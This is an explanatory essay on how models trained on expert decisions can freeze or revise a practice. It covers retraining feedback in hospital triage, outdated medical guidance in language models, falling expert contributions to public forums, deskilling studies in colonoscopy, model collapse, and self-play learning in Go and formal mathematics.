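Retraining can make this worse, as *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with an artificial example. The example can be pictured as a lender whose applicants would all repay. Nine in ten are type A, and the rest are type B.

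1. The lender's model has one adjustable number, which can't be negative. Increasing it raises the estimated chance that type B will repay and lowers the estimate for type A.
2. If the number starts anywhere above zero, the lender accepts only type B.
3. Every borrower repays, so retraining on these loans increases the number as far as it will go. The model becomes more confident that type A won't repay, without the lender ever having tried them.
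4. With everybody's outcomes, the best value would have been zero, and at zero the lender accepts all applicants.

A more flexible model could estimate the two types separately, but it would still have no data on type A. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training against the worst case for rejected applicants, assuming their chance of repaying falls within set limits. In their lending simulation, the results came close to those from training with all the outcomes. The limits must come from knowledge outside the record or from an assumption about how much repayment rates can change.

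### When the model shapes the next record

Once staff start following a model's advice, their decisions become partly the model's own, and engineers may then use them to retrain it. Suppose the nurses now believe that 90% of patients with a cough need a second oxygen reading. The old record shows one for only 10%, so the model recommends it for 10%. The nurses follow the model for 80% of patients and their own judgment for the other 20%. In the next record, the share of patients with a second reading is

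0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26%

If engineers retrain the model on this record alone, it recommends the reading for 26% of patients, and the cycle repeats. The table shows the share for whom the model recommends it:

| How often nurses follow the model | At the start | After 1 retraining | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 80% | 10% | 26% | 49% | 81% |
| 95% | 10% | 14% | 21% | 42% |
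| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Hardt (2026) analyzes equations of this form in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* and concludes that, with suitable adjustments to the training, repeated retraining moves toward whatever part of the data doesn't depend on the model, even if the model's influence is much stronger. Here that part is the nurses' independent judgment. Feedback then delays the revision without preventing it, as long as the nurses sometimes decide for themselves and keep the skill to do so.

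The calculation assumes that the model recommends the reading in the same proportion as it appears in the record. If the model can't tell these patients apart and always recommends the more common action, it starts by recommending no second readings. The next record shows them for 0.2 × 90%, or 18% of patients. That is still a minority, so the advice never changes. With these numbers, the same thing happens whenever nurses follow the model more than about 44% of the time.

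Feedback can also make a good warning look false. Suppose a model flags patients who are about to get worse, and nurses treat them early enough to prevent it. In the new records, flagged patients do well, so a retrained model may stop flagging similar patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls such a loop self-negating. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires recent data from patients whose doctors did not use the model. Those patients would miss any benefit the model provides.

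### Language models and superseded guidance

A language model's training text may include several editions of the same guideline, and the older ones have had longer to spread. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found more mentions of older medical reviews than of newer ones in one model's publicly available training data. They also collected 1,535 questions that Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, had examined more than once. Its verdict had changed on 512 of them. Eight language models gave the old verdict on 32% to 41% of these, but there were only three possible answers, so random guessing would produce the old verdict about a third of the time.

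*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative test, because it included wrong answers besides the superseded guidance. On 721 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5 chose the current guidance 70.7% of the time, the superseded guidance 15.1% and one of two invented alternatives 2.9%. Most of the wrong recommendations it chose had therefore once been correct.

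A model can follow revised guidelines much more closely when it is given the new document. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, tested GPT-4 within days of the World Health Organization publishing new guidelines for hepatitis B in 2024. One of their five invented patients had a raised liver enzyme and a virus level of 3,000 units per milliliter. The old guidelines recommended treatment above 20,000 and the new ones above 2,000. Seven doctors rated GPT-4's advice, judging it consistent with the new guidelines in 51% of ratings without the document and 91% with it attached.

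Letting a model search for the document is less reliable. In Guan and colleagues' study, one search system raised GPT-5's accuracy from 79.7% to 85.3%, but another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure they examined, the model had found the right guideline along with other documents, which they think may have conflicted with it.

Models often apply a revision incompletely even when they are given the right evidence. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers, and 91.6% were clinically correct, but only 77.9% included every important part of the revision. Reliance on the old guidance explains only some of this. Qwen3-4B, the small model that the researchers studied most closely, kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, while 41.5% were incomplete. Telling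 it to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share with outdated content to 4.3% but didn't measurably improve completeness. Some omissions matter, since two doctors who checked 300 answers judged 144 incomplete and 61 of those clinically wrong.

Programmers have a similar problem with software libraries, whose developers rename functions, retire them or change their inputs. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 older models on 270 changes made after the models' training data ended. With a short description of the change, the models at least partly adopted it in 75% of their programs, and 43% of those programs ran. With full documentation, the figures were 93% and 66%. Small changes to familiar functions caused the most trouble, possibly because they conflict most directly with what a model has learned.

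A program that calls a missing function usually crashes, so the programmer finds out immediately, but a doctor can't tell from one patient that stockings make no difference.

### How a profession changes its mind

Revising a medical practice usually starts when somebody notices failures or doubts that a treatment works. Colleagues argue about the reasons, researchers run a trial, and a committee changes the standard. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found 11 cases in which a medical society withdrew a recommendation without replacing it. The societies presented new evidence for 10 of them and cited randomized trials for 7. (Ryle's point that experience modifies an intelligent practice applies to professions as well as to individuals.)

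A model trained only on decisions can help with some of the work of revising a practice. It can flag a decision that differs from those in similar cases, but without data on outcomes it can't identify which decision was wrong. It also can't supply reasons for keeping or changing the practice. In a trial, it could apply the old practice consistently to some patients while staff try a new rule on others. People still have to decide whether the old practice is worth questioning and what counts as a better result.

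Language models can do more than models trained only on past practice, because they have also learned from papers and arguments. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) asked two models with web search to update a 2021 German-language guideline on a group of rare lymphomas, then compared the results with the official revision, which appeared two months later. One model anticipated 37% of the revision's 30 substantive changes, and the other 40%. The models tended to overstate the evidence and presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard treatment for German patients. The guideline committee was more cautious and often listed a new treatment as one option among several.

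The models were much better at narrower tasks. They extracted details from individual trials with up to 99.2% accuracy. When the researchers had models check 28 existing guidelines, the models found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline and some errors that could affect patients, such as invalid scoring formulas. Training beyond imitation may partly explain these results.

### When a model speeds revision up

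Professions are also slow to revise their practices. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that practitioners give up ineffective treatments slowly and with resistance. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of their uses of outdated functions. It can take years to persuade thousands of doctors to stop using stockings. A developer can change a model's advice in every hospital at once, though a mistaken update would spread just as fast.

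If a language model looks up the current guideline before answering, a hospital can change its advice by replacing the document, without retraining the model. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, looking up guidelines reduced the rate of unsupported content in models' answers from 42% to 4%, as judged by another model. Language models also don't always favor older guidance. Guan and colleagues found that models were much worse at recalling what a superseded guideline had said than at giving the current recommendation.

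A model trained on past decisions can also expose inconsistencies that staff have overlooked. A hospital could train one model on the day shift's decisions and another on the night shift's, then run both on the same patient records. If the night model regularly assigns less urgent levels, the nurses have a specific difference to discuss. They would still need patient outcomes to decide which shift was right, and they should check whether the night nurses were responding to something missing from the records.

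### Who sees the results and who may change the target

Whether a model keeps a practice from changing or helps to revise it depends mainly on who monitors the results and who has the authority to change what the model is trained to do. Suppose the company that supplies the triage model monitors only how often the model agrees with the nurses. When the nurses adopt the second oxygen reading, agreement falls. The company might conclude that the nurses have become less consistent and advise them to follow the model more closely.

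Another hospital could use the same model but have a doctor find out what happened to the patients it sent home, including a random sample whom nurses assessed without the model. If patients with a cough keep coming back sicker, a committee can change the rule that week and tell the engineers which old decisions to relabel. This requires both the doctor's findings and the committee's authority. Nurses often see failures first, but only a company that never sees the patients may have the right to change the model.

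Training a model on outcomes can find better actions than any in the record, but someone still has to choose which outcome to reward. If a model were rewarded only for shortening waits in the emergency department, it would not learn to change its advice when a patient came back the next day unable to breathe.

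## Does the model depend on new data from human experts?

A model that imitates experts may shrink the supply of data it needs to stay up to date. The worry is about a loop:

1. A hospital trains a model on its nurses' decisions, and the model takes over part of their work.
2. The nurses make fewer decisions of their own, so they get less practice and add less to the record.
3. Diseases and treatments change, so the model needs new decisions to learn from.
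4. The decisions it gets come from fewer and perhaps less skilled people, or from the model itself.

The loop can do harm even if the nurses lose no skill. Suppose engineers need 500 decisions by nurses about patients with a new disease before a retrained model handles such patients well, and the hospital sees ten of these patients a week. Collecting the decisions takes 50 weeks if nurses assess every patient, but almost ten years if the model assesses nine out of ten.

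How much this matters depends on whether anything other than an expert's decision can show the model that it was right.

### Programmers stop asking in public

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and AI developers have used its archive as training data. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) measured how activity there changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users could not easily use ChatGPT, and with two mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Within six months, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Experts' posts declined about as much as beginners' posts, and the votes that posts received hardly changed, so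 the site was losing good posts as well as weak ones.

Stack Overflow had already been shrinking, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. But the weekly count then fell by another 20,000 in half a year, and it kept falling. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) compares that month's total with a peak of 207,204 in March 2014. Unfriendly moderation probably drove some people away too, though users had complained about it long before ChatGPT.

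Advanced questions make up a growing share of what people ask, but their number may have fallen. That would weaken one hopeful reply to the loop, which is that models take over the routine questions while people go on producing knowledge about the hard ones, where the record is thinnest. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that among questions about the programming language Python, the share of basic ones fell from about 33% to 7% in three years, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. But the total number of questions also fell sharply. If these shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to about 1,800 in December 2025.

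Some of this knowledge has moved into conversations with chatbots. A programmer who tries a chatbot's suggestion and pastes the error message back into the chat records what failed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that such data belong to the company that runs the model. That company may have plenty of new training data while the public archive goes out of date.

### Doctors who work with a detector

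The loop also depends on experts losing skill when a model helps them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. The detector was on some days and off others. In the three months before it was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the detector.

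Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred.

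The study is harder to interpret because, even with the detector on, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, below the original 28.4%. This difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that unaided performance had dropped so far that the detector only seemed to help. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

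*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with a detector. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

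| | Before | With the detector | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The detector helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after losing the detector than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues note that when the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using a detector on other days, so the decline may be temporary. If it is, a hospital could collect sound unaided decisions by switching the model off for a while. A larger study at one center, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in unaided detection over three years, although doctors may improve in that time, which could hide a loss.

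All these doctors had learned to do colonoscopies before they got a detector. The effect on beginners may be larger. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomized trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a short coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, a skill close to noticing anomalies. Beginners also learn from routine questions, so handing those to a model could reduce the number of people who can later answer hard ones.

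People don't always need the skills they lose. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. The technology improved until many of those complications no longer required open surgery.

### Training on copies of copies

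When human data run short, developers can train a model on text or decisions that another model produced. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that doing this repeatedly can degrade the models. Rare cases disappear first, even if each model learns its training data perfectly.

Suppose the first record describes 1,000 patients, one of whom has a rare condition. A model learns that the condition occurs in 0.1% of patients and generates a new record of 1,000, on which engineers train the next model. The new record contains no such patient with a probability of 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. Once the condition is missing from a record, no later model can bring it back. If it happens to appear twice, the next model will treat it as twice as common, but it can still vanish in a later round. The probability that a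 condition has disappeared depends on how common it was to begin with:

| Patients with the condition in the first record | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 84% | 96% |
| 10 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 18% | 68% |
| 100 in 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 2% |

A model that always gives the most probable answer would lose rare cases sooner. *Clinical Model Autophagy* argues that hospitals are at risk because AI now writes some medical records, and later models may train on them. Rare diseases and unusual symptoms in those records could gradually be replaced by descriptions of a typical patient.

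The example assumes that each new record replaces the last. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to add new data to what they already have. They confirmed that replacing the data tends to lead to collapse, but their models did not collapse when they kept the original data and added each generation's output. For a simple type of model, they proved that the error stays below a fixed limit however many generations there are. In the hospital example, adding new records to the old ones would keep the patient with the rare condition in the data permanently.

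Later researchers have disputed how much this settles. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persisted when real and generated data were mixed, and another which argues that accumulating data only delays it. Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict. Under the strictest definition listed in *Context Collapse* (2026), a model has collapsed if its error is any higher than it would be with training on real data alone. A model whose error rises a little and then levels off has collapsed by that definition, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues would say that it has not.

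Keeping the original record preserves the knowledge in it, but in the hospital's old record, patients with a mild cough can wait. Mixing that record with generated data, however carefully, won't teach the model about the new disease. For that, the model needs outside information, which can come from an expert's decisions or from a check on the model's own output. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which generated examples that passed a check were much better training material than unchecked ones, and in some settings better than the full set of human-written examples.

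### Go without human games

Outcome training takes this idea furthest, and its best-known success is in the board game Go. To build its program AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a network to imitate strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from their games, until it could predict the human move 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved the network by having it play against versions of itself, and the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

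When AlphaGo searched through possible moves, the network trained to imitate human players produced better candidates than the stronger network trained further by reinforcement learning. The developers thought this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had concentrated on a single best one.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games at all. It started with random moves and the rules, and learned as follows:

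1. For each position, a network estimates how good each possible move is and who will win.
2. A search uses these estimates to look ahead, and arrives at better probabilities for the moves.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself this way, and the rules decide the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and to predict the actual winner.

Leaving out a small technical term, training minimizes this quantity for each position:

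loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's prediction of z, π(a) is the probability the search assigned to move a, and p(a) is the probability the network assigned to it. The second term has the same form as the loss in behavioral cloning. In this sense AlphaGo Zero still imitates an expert, but the expert is its own search, which improves as the network does.

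After three days and nearly five million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Chess models trained only on human games can outplay the people they copy, but only by a limited amount.

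AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences that human players had developed over centuries, and later abandoned some of them for others. Nothing in the training of a model that only imitates human games would lead it to make that change. But Go is unusually well suited to learning by self-play, because the program had the exact rules, could play millions of games without risk to anyone, and always received the correct result.

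David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to extend this approach beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up most of the high-quality human data that can still improve a strong model, and that imitation can't produce insights people haven't had. They propose that future systems learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from the world, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results.

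They object particularly to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an action before anybody has tried it. An expert can read a cake recipe and judge it, but someone who eats the cake has better information. A system that depends on the expert's opinion can't discover a good recipe that experts underrate. People still report whether the cake was good, but they do so as users and needn't know how to bake.

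### Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

Two studies from 2025 compared the methods in language models and seem to disagree. Chu, Zhai and colleagues, in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained copies of one model either to imitate correct answers or by reinforcement learning, and then changed the rules. In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model found its way through city streets, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. These are the success rates under the changed rules when the tasks were given as text:

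| | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Training by imitation left the model less able to adapt than before. Its score of 1.3% suggests that it had mostly lost the ability to follow the new instruction, rather than its sense of direction. But reinforcement learning still needed a first stage of imitating answers. When the researchers skipped that stage, the model's replies were too disorderly for rewards to improve them.

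Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They gave models many attempts at each problem. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 95% and zero. The trained model does much better with one attempt at each problem, but with 200 attempts, the original model has a 98% chance of solving B at least once, while the trained model has no chance.

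The same pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when both had few attempts, but the originals matched or overtook them when both had many. In these experiments, reinforcement learning made a model more reliable at what it could already do, while training it to imitate a stronger model added new solutions.

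The findings are compatible because Chu and colleagues measured whether a skill survives a change of rules, while Yue and colleagues measured whether new skills appear. Yue and colleagues' result may also depend on how long the training lasts. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It then solved some problems that it had failed in every attempt before this training.

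### Proofs that a computer can check

Models can go far when a machine can check their success, as it can in mathematics. A program can verify every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, so a model can attempt a huge number of proofs and learn which ones work without taking up any mathematician's time. Silver and Sutton give the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

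In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, so it made no reported progress on roughly nine out of ten. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, says about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

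In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted on his blog that both proofs have versions for Lean. No record of expert decisions contained these proofs, so the models were not reproducing an existing answer.

Mathematicians no longer have to demonstrate how to solve each new kind of problem, and new human proofs matter less than they did. But outcome training doesn't account for all of the model's ability, since language models first learn from text that mathematicians wrote. People also still decide which statements are worth proving, which Lean doesn't check.

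### Where experts remain the training signal

In most professional work, results are harder to learn from than in Go or mathematics. They may come too late, people may disagree about which results are good, or the outcome that matters may be too rare. Suppose a new triage rule halves the rate of a serious complication from 1% to 0.5%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting this reliably takes about 4,700 patients under each rule. AlphaGo Zero could play that many games in minutes, but a hospital might need years to see that many patients, and it can't let a model learn by making random decisions about them.

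Many jobs include parts of both kinds:

| Work | How the result becomes known | Main training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a board game | The rules decide, at the end of each game | Outcomes |
| Proving a stated theorem | A program checks the proof | Outcomes |
| Making a program pass its tests | The tests run within minutes | Outcomes |
| Keeping a program easy to change | Over years, and programmers disagree | Expert judgment |
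| Finding polyps | A laboratory examines what doctors remove, but a missed growth may not show up for years | Both |
| Triage | Some patients get worse within hours, but nobody sees what another level would have done | Both |
| Commanding an unusual fire | Once, with no second attempt | Expert judgment |
| Sentencing an offender | People disagree about what a sentence should achieve | Expert judgment |

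The loop is therefore least worrying for jobs in the first three rows. If programmers stopped discussing how to fix a certain error, a model could still try out fixes and keep the ones that work. The loop is most worrying where experts are the only check, because a decline in their skill would degrade the training signal and no outcome would reveal it. Methods that need a live expert, such as DAgger, would also work less well in those fields.

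A simulator can reduce a model's need for new data from human experts. Pilots and firefighters already practice in simulators, and a model could train in one without putting anyone at risk. But people have to build the simulator, and the model can learn from it only what they know. For example, a simulated emergency department built before an epidemic of a new disease would include no patients with that disease.

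In the hypothetical hospital, the first patients with the disease get worse within six hours, soon enough for a model to learn from the outcomes if someone links each one to the triage decision. But at ten patients a week, a model trained on outcomes would have very little data for months. A nurse might become suspicious after three patients and ask for a second oxygen reading, and her decisions would be the best data available until enough outcomes came in.
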